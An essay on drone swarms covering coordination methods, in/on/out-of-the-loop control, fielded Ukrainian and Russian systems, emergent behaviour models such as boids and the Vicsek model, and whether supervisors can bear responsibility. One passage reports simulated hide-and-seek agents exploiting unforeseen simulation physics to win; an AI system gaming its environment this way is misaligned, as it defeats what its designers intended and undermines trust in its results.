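# Drone swarms, unpredictable behaviour and the responsibility of human supervisors

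## Drone swarms, supervisory control and the argument against it

A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate towards a common goal and that a person directs as a group rather than one by one. Armies want swarms because one person can put many drones over a target at once, and because the swarm can carry on after losing some of them. Under what engineers call supervisory control, software steers the drones, divides the work among them and, in some designs, selects and attacks targets, while a human supervisor watches and intervenes if something goes wrong.

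Critics of supervisory control argue that nobody can reliably predict what a large swarm will do as a group, so a person who only watches it cannot be responsible for what it does. Defenders reply that whoever sends a weapon into battle is responsible for it, however it works internally, and that a supervisor who can call off an attack is a real safeguard. Much of the dispute is about the engineering and how much of it already exists.

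### What makes a group of drones a swarm

In Operation Spider's Web, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airbases across several time zones with roughly 100 small drones, which it had smuggled close to their targets in wooden containers. Each drone reportedly had its own pilot, according to *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), Burak Oktenli's article on the law of war for the Lieber Institute. People therefore coordinated the attack, and it was not a swarm attack even though it looked like one. To find out who decided to hit a particular aircraft, an investigator can look for the pilot of the drone that hit it.

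The drones did not coordinate among themselves. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, a paper for a European network of arms-control institutes, uses such coordination to distinguish swarms from other groups of drones. If operators control each machine separately, they have a multi-robot system. If several machines attack at once without coordinating among themselves, she calls the result a proto-swarm. Whether a group is a swarm does not depend on its size, as Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) also point out in *Swarm Robotics*, their study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Three drones that divide a task among themselves count as a swarm even though a hundred separately piloted ones do not.

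Missile salvoes are closer to the boundary of what counts as a swarm. A launcher can fire Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missiles in a salvo in which the leading missile takes the highest-priority target, the next takes the second, and so on. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a reprint of a 2026 article from The Economist, counts this as the simplest level of swarming because it keeps the missiles from all attacking the same tank. But a fixed order can achieve that without the missiles communicating in flight, and by Verbruggen's test such a salvo is not yet a swarm.

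The Russian V2U attack drones respond to one another. Their makers give each aircraft wings of a different colour. A red drone might take the top target and an orange one the next, and if the orange drone's camera shows the red one missing, the orange drone takes over the red one's target. The same article describes how this can go wrong. A drone that loses sight of the one before it in the order may move up too soon and cause those after it to do the same. No programmer wrote this group response into any single drone. It is a small example of emergent behaviour, meaning group behaviour that arises from interactions among the members.

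### Four ways to coordinate

Suppose six drones have found three trucks and have to divide them among themselves. *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015), an early essay by a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, lists four ways they could do it.

Under centralized control, every drone sends what it sees to one planner, which sends each drone its task. Under hierarchical control, the planner assigns the trucks to "squad" leaders, which divide them among the drones they lead. Coordination by consensus has no planner. The drones exchange votes or bids, and the drone with the best bid, perhaps the nearest one, gets the truck. Emergent coordination can work without any messages. A drone whose camera shows two others diving at one truck turns towards another, and many such local reactions divide the work among the drones, much as a flock forms without a leader.

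Scharre and Verbruggen give broadly the same account of what each method gains and loses.

| Coordination | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Centralized | Finds a good-enough plan quickly; easiest to plan in advance | Needs high bandwidth and heavy computation; fails if the leader is lost |
| Hierarchical | Squad leaders can react on the spot | Each layer delays reports and orders; losing a leader hurts its squad |
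| Consensus | Works on low bandwidth; no single point of failure | Agreement takes time; people cannot readily perceive it forming |
| Emergent | Can work with no direct communication, so jamming does not stop it; simple drones suffice | Each drone acts on local information; specific actions are hard to predict |

Speed can count in favour of either centralized or decentralized control. A central planner reaches a decent overall plan sooner, but a decentralized swarm reacts sooner to local events because its drones don't have to send reports to a planner and wait for orders.

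The trade-offs also show that an objection to all swarms is too broad. Verbruggen notes that many roboticists would not call a centralized group a swarm at all, and she finds the most pressing problems of control in decentralized swarms, especially emergent ones. But the same trade-offs support one of the critics' better arguments. An army chooses decentralized coordination because it expects the enemy to jam its radio links. Jamming also cuts off the supervisor, so the swarms that are hardest to predict will tend to fly where a supervisor is least able to reach them.

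Scharre expects the best swarms to use bandwidth while they have it and fall back on decentralized coordination when they lose it, and he suggests that a commander could use different coordination methods for different phases of a mission. Whatever the method, engineers must also choose the composition rule, which combines the readings or votes of individual drones into one group action. They might require every drone to confirm a target independently before it attacks, or they might have the whole group follow one lead drone. Oktenli argues in his Lieber Institute article that engineers fix this rule long before any supervisor starts work. If the design did not require a human decision at some step, an investigator will not find one there afterwards.

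### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary for the human part comes from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which the organisation wrote with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It sorts robotic weapons by what a person does when the weapon selects a target and attacks it:

- In the loop: the weapon attacks only after a person approves the attack.
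- On the loop: the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can override it.
- Out of the loop: the weapon selects and attacks targets with no person approving, watching or able to intervene.

In this vocabulary, a supervisor is the person on the loop, who is not necessarily the commander who ordered the swarm's use.

Human Rights Watch uses the term "fully autonomous weapon" for weapons with humans out of the loop and also for weapons with humans nominally on the loop whose supervision is so limited that it hardly counts. Its report quotes the defence writer Peter Singer on C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Singer says the operator has half a second to override the system, and few operators will challenge what they take to be the machine's better judgment. Half a second plainly allows very little supervision,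 but the report gives no figure for how much is enough, and much of the later dispute about swarms is over that threshold.

The case for accepting a person on the loop is strongest in defence against mass attack. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, a drone designed to destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The article argues that more civilians and soldiers could die if an operator had to approve every interception during a saturation attack. That seems right when the target is an unmanned weapon in the air. The argument applies less well to a swarm looking for vehicles on the ground, where a wrong choice of target may kill the people the defence was meant to protect.

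One weapon can also pass from one category to another in flight, since the terms describe what a person can do at a given moment. If the enemy jams the link to a drone that needs an operator's approval before it strikes, the drone either abandons the attack or completes it alone, depending on an instruction that someone entered before launch. If it completes the attack, it has changed from a human-in-the-loop weapon to a human-out-of-the-loop one. The switch can also be deliberate. Human Rights Watch describes a South Korean sentry gun, the SGR-1, that could not fire without a human command as South Korea then used it, but that reportedly had an automatic mode. A supervisor with a working link may still lose the ability to intervene when more happens on the screen than one person can take in. Because a swarm's category can change from minute to minute, the label in a brochure is not enough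 to establish it.

### What armies have fielded

The best-documented swarms in combat are small. To Vima's *AI Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report of September 2025, describes attacks that used software from Swarmer, a company with Ukrainian roots. Ukrainian forces first used the software about a year earlier to lay mines, and later used it against Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. An officer told the newspaper that his unit had used it more than a hundred times, usually with three drones, and that others had flown as many as eight. In a common mission, one drone scouts a Russian trench and maps a route for two bombers, and the software determines which bomber releases its load and when. The bombers are large quadcopters that can each drop 25 small bombs or grenades along a trench line, according to Ukrainska Pravda's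 *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025). Such a mission takes a planner, a navigator and a drone operator, compared with nine people without the software.

These combat figures come mainly from an officer who uses the system. The larger figures for Swarmer describe tests, plans and design capacity, not combat. Its chief executive says the company has tested the software with up to 25 drones, and the company says it is preparing a test with more than 100. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of the newspaper's findings, says the software is designed to manage 690 drones.

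The human's role in a Swarmer mission is not entirely clear. The company says that a person ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger. According to To Vima, the operator gives the drones a zone to search and "the command to engage when it is spotted", but that command could come before or after the sighting. If it comes before, the person is at most on the loop. *Drone Swarms Go to War* says that the operator orders strikes on targets that appear in the scout's video, which would put the person in the loop. It adds that the operator can abort a mission but can transmit to the swarm only once a minute. An operator who notices a mistake five seconds after one transmission would have to wait 55 seconds for the next, far longer than a bomb takes to fall.

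Pasika, a system from the Lviv company Sine Engineering, more clearly keeps a human in the loop for the attack. According to The Straits Times, the drones find their own way to an area and circle there, communicating by radio, until the operator instructs them to strike targets that the operator has identified. A National Guard operator with the call sign Samosud, who uses Pasika, says it has been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for drones flown singly, but his account includes no figures.

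A third report concerns drones with no human in the loop. In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that around mid-2024 ten quadcopters had attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what he called "Terminator" mode. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian news article on the interview, reports that the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then became fully autonomous, after which nobody could see their video or intervene. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found, in Kokhanovskyy's words, "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), which quotes him, describes the attack as a one-off test.

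The evidence for the reported strike is one developer's account, and there is no footage. Kyiv has not confirmed the attack and is unlikely to, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), and Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack on a target. Small Wars Journal calls the ten drones a swarm, but none of these accounts describes them coordinating, so they may have been ten separate autonomous weapons sent to the same field. If the report is true, it is evidence that people have launched weapons they could neither watch nor recall, but weak evidence about how a swarm behaves.

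The Ukrainian operations are far from the swarms critics have in mind. Bob Tollast, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told the Wall Street Journal that they fall short of a full swarm, which could mean hundreds of drones moving together and reacting autonomously. Some Ukrainian analysts cited by The Straits Times think that mature swarms of even tens of drones are two or three years away, largely because the radio networks that let drones share data are hard to scale up. Swarmer's users had a similar problem early on, when their drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded the network. Larger groups have flown in demonstrations. The United States released more than 100 small drones from three fighter jets in 2016, and its research agency DARPA later ran field trials of large swarms under a programme called OFFSET. In March 2026 Russian commentators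 described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front, but nobody has established that those drones coordinated with one another.

Forecasts about drone swarms have a poor record, with some too early and others too late. Human Rights Watch cites a 2011 British defence ministry estimate that fully autonomous swarms could be available in 2025. In 2019, Verbruggen put operational military swarms a few decades away, but small ones were in combat within about five years. Critics fear a combination of large numbers, coordination among the drones and attacks that no person approves. No confirmed operation has yet combined all three. Spider's Web used large numbers of drones, the drones in Swarmer's groups coordinate with each other, and the Bakhmut drones reportedly attacked without human approval.

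### The argument

The critics' case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The people who launch a large autonomous swarm cannot reliably foresee its behaviour.
2. A supervisor cannot make up for this, being unable to see, understand and stop the swarm in time.
3. People are responsible only for what they could foresee and control.
4. So the supervisor cannot bear the responsibility that the role assigns.

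Supervision is supposed to catch behaviour that nobody could have predicted at launch. The argument needs its second premise because a supervisor might see such behaviour coming twenty minutes into the mission, and might stop it.

A recent version of the case is *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, in which the legal scholar León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes that AI-enabled weapons show emergent behaviour that nobody can fully predict, that swarms are decentralized by definition, and that blaming a person becomes highly questionable once human control is an illusion. Parts of this are oversimplified. Two of Scharre's four methods of coordination are not decentralized. And "emergent" here means that a learning system may find strategies its designers did not foresee, which a single drone could do. The emergent behaviour of a swarm is different and can appear even when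 every member follows simple, fixed rules.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give the first premise better support. They find no general method that explains how the rules of individual robots relate to the behaviour of the group. But they also deny that swarming inevitably means losing human control, so their finding does not establish the critics' conclusion. Much depends on what "behaviour" covers. No one can predict the path of each drone, and perhaps no one needs to. It may still be possible to predict whether the swarm will stay inside its assigned area, or attack only the kind of target it was sent to find.

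Critics can support the second premise with Verbruggen, who reports that operators struggle to form an accurate picture of a swarm's state, that its signals arrive late or out of step, and that some researchers doubt an operator could abort the mission if the swarm began to act dangerously. Defenders can reply that control need not depend on the supervisor reacting quickly, because a commander can set limits before launch on the swarm's area, duration, target types and number of attacks. Such limits may keep the swarm under human control but leave the supervisor little to do, so the supervisor's own responsibility would still be in doubt.

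The third premise is a moral claim on which critics disagree. Human Rights Watch thought it difficult and arguably unfair to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer liable for what a fully autonomous weapon does. Verbruggen insists that humans must remain completely accountable, but asks whether it is just to place that burden on an operator who is struggling to control the weapon. Castellanos-Jankiewicz himself records the opposing view, that those who deploy the weapon remain responsible for the consequences. Defenders of that view can argue that a person who knowingly launches something unpredictable has foreseen at least its unpredictability. If they are wrong, and nobody else is responsible either, the result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone ought to answer although no person meets the conditions for being responsible. The argument alone does not establish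 such a gap, because it covers only the supervisor and not the commander or the designers.

An invented case makes the premises concrete. A commander sends 40 drones to spend 30 minutes searching a 4 km by 4 km square for armoured vehicles. The drones coordinate among themselves and attack whatever their software classifies as an armoured vehicle, without asking for approval. One supervisor watches them on a screen and has an abort command. Enemy fire brings down some of the drones. The rest regroup and then attack tractors at the edge of a village inside the square. No test before launch had shown any such behaviour.

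The drones kept to their limits on area and time but not to the limit on target type. A supervisor who divided the half hour evenly would have had 45 seconds for each of the 40 drones, and the abort command could save the people by the tractors only if it reached the drones before they struck. The case does not yet show that swarming was to blame. A single drone can mistake a tractor for an armoured vehicle, and engineers can look for that fault by testing drones one at a time. If instead the losses changed how the surviving drones combined their readings, so that the group now acted on a doubtful sighting, tests of single drones would never have revealed the fault, and the case would support the critics' first premise. What the supervisor knew also matters. Someone who knew that the engineers had never tested the swarm after heavy losses, and who let it fly on as the losses mounted, does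 not bear the same responsibility as someone whom the engineers had assured that it would cope.

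## How a swarm produces behaviour nobody programmed

If the attack on the tractors did come from the way the 40 drones affected one another, an investigator who took any one of them apart would find nothing wrong with it. The usual illustration is a flock of simulated birds. The computer animator Craig Reynolds wanted to show a flock on screen without plotting every bird's path by hand. *Flocks, Herds, and Schools* (Reynolds, 1987) describes how he gave each simulated bird, or "boid", the same three rules and let the flock form by itself.

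### Three rules that make a flock

Programmers now usually call the rules separation, alignment and cohesion. Reynolds had other names for them, and he ranked them by urgency:

1. Separation: steer away from neighbours that are too close.
2. Alignment: match the speed and heading of nearby neighbours.
3. Cohesion: steer towards the middle of the nearby neighbours.

No rule refers to the flock as a whole. Each boid responds only to others within a certain distance, and more strongly to nearer ones. At every step the program calculates how much acceleration each rule calls for, then allocates it in order of urgency up to the most the boid can manage. If the maximum is 1.0 and separation calls for 0.6, alignment for 0.3 and cohesion for 0.5, the first two get their full amounts and cohesion gets the remaining 0.1. If a neighbour swerves closer and separation now calls for 1.0, the other two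 rules have no effect until the danger has passed.

A simulation can start with boids at random positions, pointing in random directions. A boid at the edge of a cluster has neighbours on one side only, so cohesion pulls it inwards. In the middle, the pulls come from all sides and nearly cancel. Separation pushes apart boids that have bunched up, so a crowd that starts too tightly packed bursts outwards. Alignment evens out differences in speed and heading, which also makes collisions less likely. Small flocks that drift within range of one another merge. Before long the whole group flies in one direction at roughly even spacing and turns together.

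The flock can also split to pass an obstacle, although Reynolds wrote no rule for splitting. A boid on the left stays with its neighbours as they pass on the left, and no rule makes it follow the boids that went right. In an earlier version, every boid steered towards the centre of the entire flock, and widely scattered boids all converged on that point at once. Reynolds fixed this by making each boid respond only to its neighbours. Acting on local information is one of the drawbacks of emergent coordination, but this flock would not have worked without it.

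Reynolds's program was deterministic, so the same starting positions and settings produced the same flight every time. He still could not predict how a new run would go, and with a deadline approaching he complained that "these darn boids seem to have a mind of their own". But two of his other observations support the defenders of supervision. A flock with nothing around it settles into steady and rather dull motion, and most of the interesting behaviour comes from obstacles. He could also lead a flock along a path by giving all the boids a common target point and moving that point ahead of them, which gave him a good deal of control over where the flock went without controlling each boid's path.

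### One rule and some noise

Reynolds judged his flocks mostly by eye. In *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles* (1995), the physicists Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues kept only the alignment rule, added random error, and quantified the resulting flocking. Their model is much simpler than a drone swarm, but the two are related. A 2026 article in Europhysics News includes imitation of nearby drones, under uncertainty, among the interactions that produce a drone swarm's collective behaviour.

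In the Vicsek model, particles move at a constant speed v across a flat square. A particle that leaves on one side comes back on the opposite side. At each time step, every particle i adopts the average heading of all the particles within a radius r, itself included, plus an error:

θᵢ(t + 1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ + Δθᵢ

The program draws the error Δθᵢ at random from the range −η/2 to +η/2, so η (eta) sets the strength of the noise. Every particle then moves one step:

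xᵢ(t + 1) = xᵢ(t) + vᵢ(t)Δt

Take a particle with a heading of 0° and two neighbours with headings of 30° and 60°. The average is 30°. If η is 20°, the error lies between −10° and +10°, and the particle's next heading lies between 20° and 40°. (The program averages sines and cosines, because the plain average of 350° and 10° would be 180°, which is the opposite of the right answer.)

To measure how well the group has aligned, Vicsek and his colleagues used what physicists call an order parameter. They added up all the velocities as arrows and divided the length of the result by the length it would have if every particle flew the same way:

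vₐ = |Σ vᵢ| / (N v)

Here N is the number of particles. The value is 1 when all particles share a heading and 0 when half fly north and half fly south. If half fly north and half fly east, it is about 0.71. For 40 particles with random headings, it is typically about 0.14 because random headings rarely cancel exactly.

The outcome depends mainly on the noise and the density of particles. Changing their speed over a hundredfold range made no difference. When there was little noise, a few particles formed small groups that moved in different directions, while with many particles, nearly all ended up moving in the same direction. At each step, averaging brings the particles' headings closer together and noise scatters them. Movement also helps keep the particles aligned. A theorem of statistical physics rules out lasting order of this kind in a large flat system at equilibrium whose members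 stay in place and only turn. *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009), a review of the debate that followed, explains that moving particles in effect interact over long distances because they carry their headings to new neighbours.

The rules make the group align, but the direction it takes depends on where the particles start and the random errors they make. No term in the formulas favours north over east. If a programmer rotated the whole starting arrangement by 90° and kept the same random errors, the run would be the same except rotated by 90°.

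A commander who gives a swarm a destination removes the uncertainty about its heading, much as Reynolds did with his target point. But the swarm's choice of target can still be uncertain. If it finds two equally suitable groups of vehicles, its rules may ensure that it concentrates on one group without determining which, so a gust of wind can affect the outcome. This matters far more than the heading if one of the groups consists of civilian tractors.

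### How abruptly order appears

Vicsek and his colleagues concluded that the order parameter rises smoothly from zero as noise falls or density increases. Grégoire and Chaté, in *Onset of collective and cohesive motion*, simulated larger systems and found that it jumps. In a system of about 33,000 particles close to the threshold, its values clustered around two levels, one for order and one for disorder. The 2009 review contradicts this finding, citing simulations in which the change stayed smooth with as many as 131,044 slow particles.

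*Phase Diagram of the Two-Dimensional Vicsek Model* (Duan, Chaté and colleagues, 2026) describes it as well known by now that the change from disorder to alignment happens in two steps, not smoothly. As the noise falls, dense bands of aligned particles first appear and travel through sparse, disordered particles. The entire group aligns only at lower noise.

Forty drones following the Vicsek rule would lose their alignment gradually as noise rose. Grégoire and Chaté say the change looks smooth in small systems, and 40 particles was the smallest number in the original simulations. The abrupt change might apply to a swarm of many thousands, which nobody has. Critics of drone swarms therefore can't use this result to argue that a swarm of 40 could flip from order to disorder without warning.

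The 2026 work supports the critics better on another point. The Vicsek model has one rule, yet after 31 years of study it still produces behaviour physicists had not seen. Duan and his colleagues also mapped when an apparently stable flock can fall apart. They took a flock that filled 38,400 by 9,600 interaction radii and inserted a patch of particles flying the opposite way. The patch measured 32 by 5 radii, less than a two-millionth of the flock's area. Under some conditions it grew steadily into the flock, and its final shape and speed did not depend on how it had started.

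Below a certain noise level, though, every such disturbance in the same simulations died out, whatever its size. An engineer who found a similar limit for a drone swarm could keep the noise below it, provided the enemy did not push the noise above it.

### Counting the possibilities

In a swarm of 40 drones, each can interact with 39 others, which gives 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs if each pair is counted once. With 80 drones there are 3,160 pairs, about four times as many. Reynolds's computing time grew the same way, quadrupling when the number of boids doubled.

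The number of joint states in a swarm grows much faster than the number of pairs of drones. Suppose each drone is always in one of ten states, such as climbing, searching, attacking or returning to base. Two drones then have 100 possible combinations, three have 1,000, and 40 have 10⁴⁰. A computer that checked a billion billion combinations a second would need more than 20,000 times the age of the universe to check them all, and adding one more drone would make that ten times longer.

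Engineers call this state space explosion. Verbruggen cites it as one reason why operators lose track of large swarms and programmers find it hard to detect and reproduce errors. Those difficulties are real, but a large number of states does not by itself make a swarm unpredictable. Forty tossed coins can land in more than a trillion different sequences, and no one can predict which will occur, but the number of heads will be between 10 and 30 more than 999 times in 1,000.

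Sometimes an engineer can rule out a whole class of states without looking at any of them. Suppose the software in every drone locks its weapon outside the assigned square. As long as the lock works and each drone determines its position correctly, none of the 10⁴⁰ joint states includes an attack outside the square, and the engineer can establish that by examining one drone.

The coins are predictable as a group because they don't affect each other, whereas interactions between drones can make a swarm either less predictable or more predictable. If each drone adopts its neighbours' judgment of what a vehicle is, one mistaken classification may spread to all 40 instead of averaging out. But interaction can also reduce the possibilities. In the Vicsek model at low noise, the particles end up with nearly the same heading, so one number describes them all. An engineer has to know what the interactions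 do to tell which of these will happen, because it can't be worked out from the size of the state space.

Most of the 780 pairs of drones may not be interacting. If 40 drones are scattered at random over the 4 km by 4 km square and respond only to others within 500 metres, about 38 pairs are in range at any moment, and a typical drone has two others within range.

### Settings that the enemy can change

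A swarm can surprise its engineers because its behaviour is sensitive to its settings. The interactive tutorial *boids explorer* notes this sensitivity in the motion of a flock, which depends on the weight given to each of three rules. Reynolds had the same trouble when he combined the rules by simple averaging. Sometimes two rules produced turns in opposite directions that cancelled out, and the boid flew straight at the wall both were meant to avoid. According to Verbruggen, programmers typically find workable settings by making small changes over a long series of experiments. Operators could adjust the settings in flight, but the effects are so hard to predict that engineers mostly settle them during development.

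Fixing a swarm's software settings should make it more predictable, but conditions outside the software also affect its behaviour. In the Vicsek model, behaviour depends mainly on density and noise, and an enemy can change both. Shooting down drones lowers the density, and jamming or smoke adds noise to the information the remaining drones receive.

The invented case shows how this could lead to an attack on tractors. Suppose the composition rule lets a drone attack only if more than half of the drones within 500 metres, itself included, classify the object as an armoured vehicle. Suppose too that every drone in range can see the tractor, and that each mistakes it for an armoured vehicle 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance of a wrong decision then depends on how many neighbours the drone has:

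| Neighbours in range | Wrong classifications needed | Chance of a wrong attack decision |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Two of three | 2.8% |
| One | Two of two | 1% |
| None | One of one | 10% |

With 40 drones scattered over the square, about one in seven has no neighbour in range. After the enemy has shot down half of them, more than one in three of the survivors has none. (These figures ignore the edges of the square, where drones have fewer neighbours.) The average chance that a drone looking at a tractor makes a wrong decision rises from about 2.6 to about 4.7 per cent, even though the surviving drones are undamaged and their software has not changed.

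Tests of a single drone would have shown the 10 per cent error rate but not how the group's error rate changes as drones are lost. However, anyone who thought to ask about losses could have calculated this before launch and barred drones without neighbours from attacking. The surprise here arises because nobody asked about losses, which is a weaker form of unpredictability than critics usually have in mind, though a common one in engineering.

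### Feedback through the surroundings

Reynolds thought that much of the complexity of real flocks might come from their surroundings. Armed drones also change their surroundings. The first strike on a column of vehicles raises smoke and makes the others scatter. If drones turn towards movement, more of them arrive and the vehicles scatter further. The swarm may end up crowded into one corner of its area even though no one sent it there and every drone is responding normally to what its camera shows.

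Some control methods deliberately use this sensitivity. Verbruggen describes virtual "pheromones", digital marks that an operator places on the map to tell drones to search an area or avoid it. She adds that an operator needs an intimate understanding of how the swarm might respond, so the method suits experienced operators better than novices.

A single autonomous weapon also responds to surroundings it has changed, but if it can attack only once, a feedback loop has little time to develop. In a swarm, the results of one drone's attack become input for all the others.

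### Rules that nobody wrote

A programmer wrote the rules for boids, although the behaviour they produced was surprising. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the rules themselves come from training. Engineers define a reward, such as one for each target found, and let many simulated drones practise together. After each round, the training program adjusts the numbers in the neural network that steers the drones to make high rewards more likely. The finished network, called a policy, converts what a drone senses into actions and may contain millions of numbers that no engineer chose.

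The best-known demonstration is a 2019 OpenAI experiment, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, in which Baker and colleagues rewarded one team of simulated agents for hiding and another for finding them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers learned to climb over the barricades on ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps. Finally, the seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it across the playing area, exploiting the way the simulation handled movement, which its programmers had not foreseen was possible.

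Learned behaviour can also be dependable. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained a driving policy over 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated traffic without showing it any human driving. In simulation, the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. The result shows that engineers can get orderly group behaviour without writing the rules for it. But traffic has lanes and signals, and other drivers seldom try to fool a car, so the result doesn't show how such a policy would cope with an opponent.

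A learned policy does not have to change in flight either. Engineers can freeze it after training, and it is then as fixed as Reynolds's rules. An engineer can read a rule such as "if the drone ahead disappears, take its place" and think through its consequences at a desk. But the numbers in a neural network do not allow this, so the engineer has to run the policy and watch. This is the kind of emergence Castellanos-Jankiewicz had in mind, and a swarm with a learned policy combines it with the kind that comes from interaction between drones.

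### Contact with an enemy

Smoke and weather may confuse a drone, but an enemy can also look for its weaknesses. An enemy that recovers a crashed drone can work out which signals the others respond to and imitate those signals. Decoys have long fooled single missiles, but in a swarm, fooling one drone may also redirect those that follow it.

Verbruggen expects control to be harder still when one emergent swarm meets another. If each side has 40 drones with ten states apiece, there are 10⁸⁰ joint states, but the main difficulty is that neither side's engineers know the other side's rules. They could simulate their own swarm perfectly and still not know what would happen, because the simulation would leave out the other swarm. Better engineering on one side can't remove that uncertainty, though a commander can limit its consequences by giving the swarm a smaller area or fewer targets.

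### The V2U's attack order

The Russian V2U is a real weapon with a group rule simple enough to work through by hand. Each drone's wing colours reportedly fix its place in the attack order. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), Russia has reportedly used it in groups of two to about half a dozen. In May 2025 the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov reported seven of them over Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. He said they formed a circle before diving and that the colours helped them recognise one another. Ukraine's defence intelligence published details of the drone's components but did not address whether it can swarm, so much of the evidence for coordination comes from Beskrestnov.

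In a hypothetical case, seven such drones are assigned seven targets, A to G, in order of priority, and smoke hides the second drone from the third. The Straits Times does not explain exactly how the software responds, but if it treats a drone out of sight as lost, the third drone moves up from target C to target B, the fourth to C, the fifth to D, the sixth to E and the seventh to F. The second drone is also still heading for B.

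Two drones now attack B and none attacks G. One blocked camera has changed the targets of five drones. If the second drone destroys B before the third arrives, another rule determines what the third does next.

The Straits Times presents the jump in the queue as a risk and reports no actual case. Its description shows that emergent behaviour can be foreseeable, since a journalist could foresee this error from the rule alone. Foreseeing it in a particular attack is difficult because it depends on where the smoke will drift. Engineers could reduce the risk by requiring a radio message before any drone moves up, but a swarm that waits for messages is easier to jam. Long War Journal presumes that the drones could communicate by mobile data or Wi-Fi.

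Beskrestnov also said that the seven drones had apparently noticed vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a nearby market, and had attacked them. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the intelligence service as saying that the V2U's key feature is its ability to search for and select targets using artificial intelligence. According to Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, such software can easily recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers, which look unlike anything else a drone is likely to see. But both armies also rely on civilian vehicles for much of their transport, and those look like any other car or van.

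If the drones did choose the vehicles at the depot by themselves, the fault probably lay in what each one accepted as a target, not in their coordination. A V2U flying alone could have made the same choice. Coordination could, however, have brought seven warheads to the depot instead of one.

### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers distinguish weak from strong emergence, and critics of drone swarms are sometimes vague about which they mean. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), Mark Bedau called a property of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules of the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step, because no formula gives the answer directly. Strong emergence, which Bedau found "uncomfortably like magic", would mean that the whole has powers of its own that nobody could derive from the parts, even with perfect knowledge and unlimited computing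 time.

Boids are an example of weak emergence. Everything the flock did followed from the program and the starting positions, and Reynolds could repeat any flight exactly, but he had to run a new flight to find out what it would look like. Nothing known about drone swarms requires strong emergence. Each drone's software, its sensors and the laws of physics determine how it moves, so a defender who points out that there is nothing mysterious about a swarm is right.

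That does not answer the critics. Their first premise is about what people can foresee with the time and information they have, so it requires only weak emergence. If a supervisor can learn what a swarm will do in the next minute only by simulating that minute, it doesn't help that the behaviour could be derived in principle.

Weak emergence also covers only some of what a group does. Duan and colleagues report that the standard equations for the Vicsek model, which treat a flock as a kind of fluid, give the basic features of the change from disorder to order. As far as the researchers know, these equations cannot produce the patterns of crossing bands that appear in simulations. So one simple rule leads to some group behaviour that theory can predict directly and some that researchers know only from running the model. The V2U's queue and the majority vote over a tractor are easier still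 to predict, because they can be worked out with pencil and paper. Critics have to show that the behaviour they fear, such as attacks on the wrong kind of target, can be predicted only by running a simulation.

Reynolds had every input to his simulation, including the position of every obstacle. A commander does not know in advance which drones the enemy will shoot down, where the smoke will drift or what rules the other side's drones follow, so a simulation can show a range of possible outcomes but not which of them will occur. Missing inputs also make a single autonomous weapon harder to predict, even without emergence. In a swarm, the effects of one unforeseen event can spread from drone to drone before anyone notices the event.

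## What is and is not predictable about a swarm

The critics' first premise is that the people who launch a swarm cannot reliably foresee its behaviour. This premise does not specify what they would need to foresee or how accurately.

### Foreseeing what, and for whom

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, distinguishes two qualities that people want in military AI. One is predictability, which means that a system does what its users expect, and the other is understandability, which means that it does so for reasons they can follow.

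A swarm can be understandable without being predictable, and vice versa. The V2U's queueing rule is easy to understand, but nobody can tell which drone will attack which target without knowing where the smoke will drift. Conversely, if a learned policy has sent the drones round the same side of a hill in all ten thousand trials, engineers can expect it to do so again even if none of them knows why.

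In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) treat predictability as the degree to which someone can answer the question "what will an AI system do?", whether the outcome is correct or incorrect. For the 40 drones searching their square for armoured vehicles, the question might be what share of the vehicles they will recognise. Even if they recognised 80 per cent in tests, they may recognise a smaller share in battle. In *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel (2021) warns that users cannot always expect an autonomous system to perform in the real world exactly as it did in testing.

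Particular actions, such as which drone searches which corner or attacks a given vehicle, are nearly impossible to foresee once enemy fire begins. A commander rarely needs to foresee them, but does need to foresee what the swarm will destroy and whom it will hurt. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons, says a commander has to know what falls within a weapon's target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that it treats as a target, including objects nobody intends to hit. In the invented case, the profile included some tractors.

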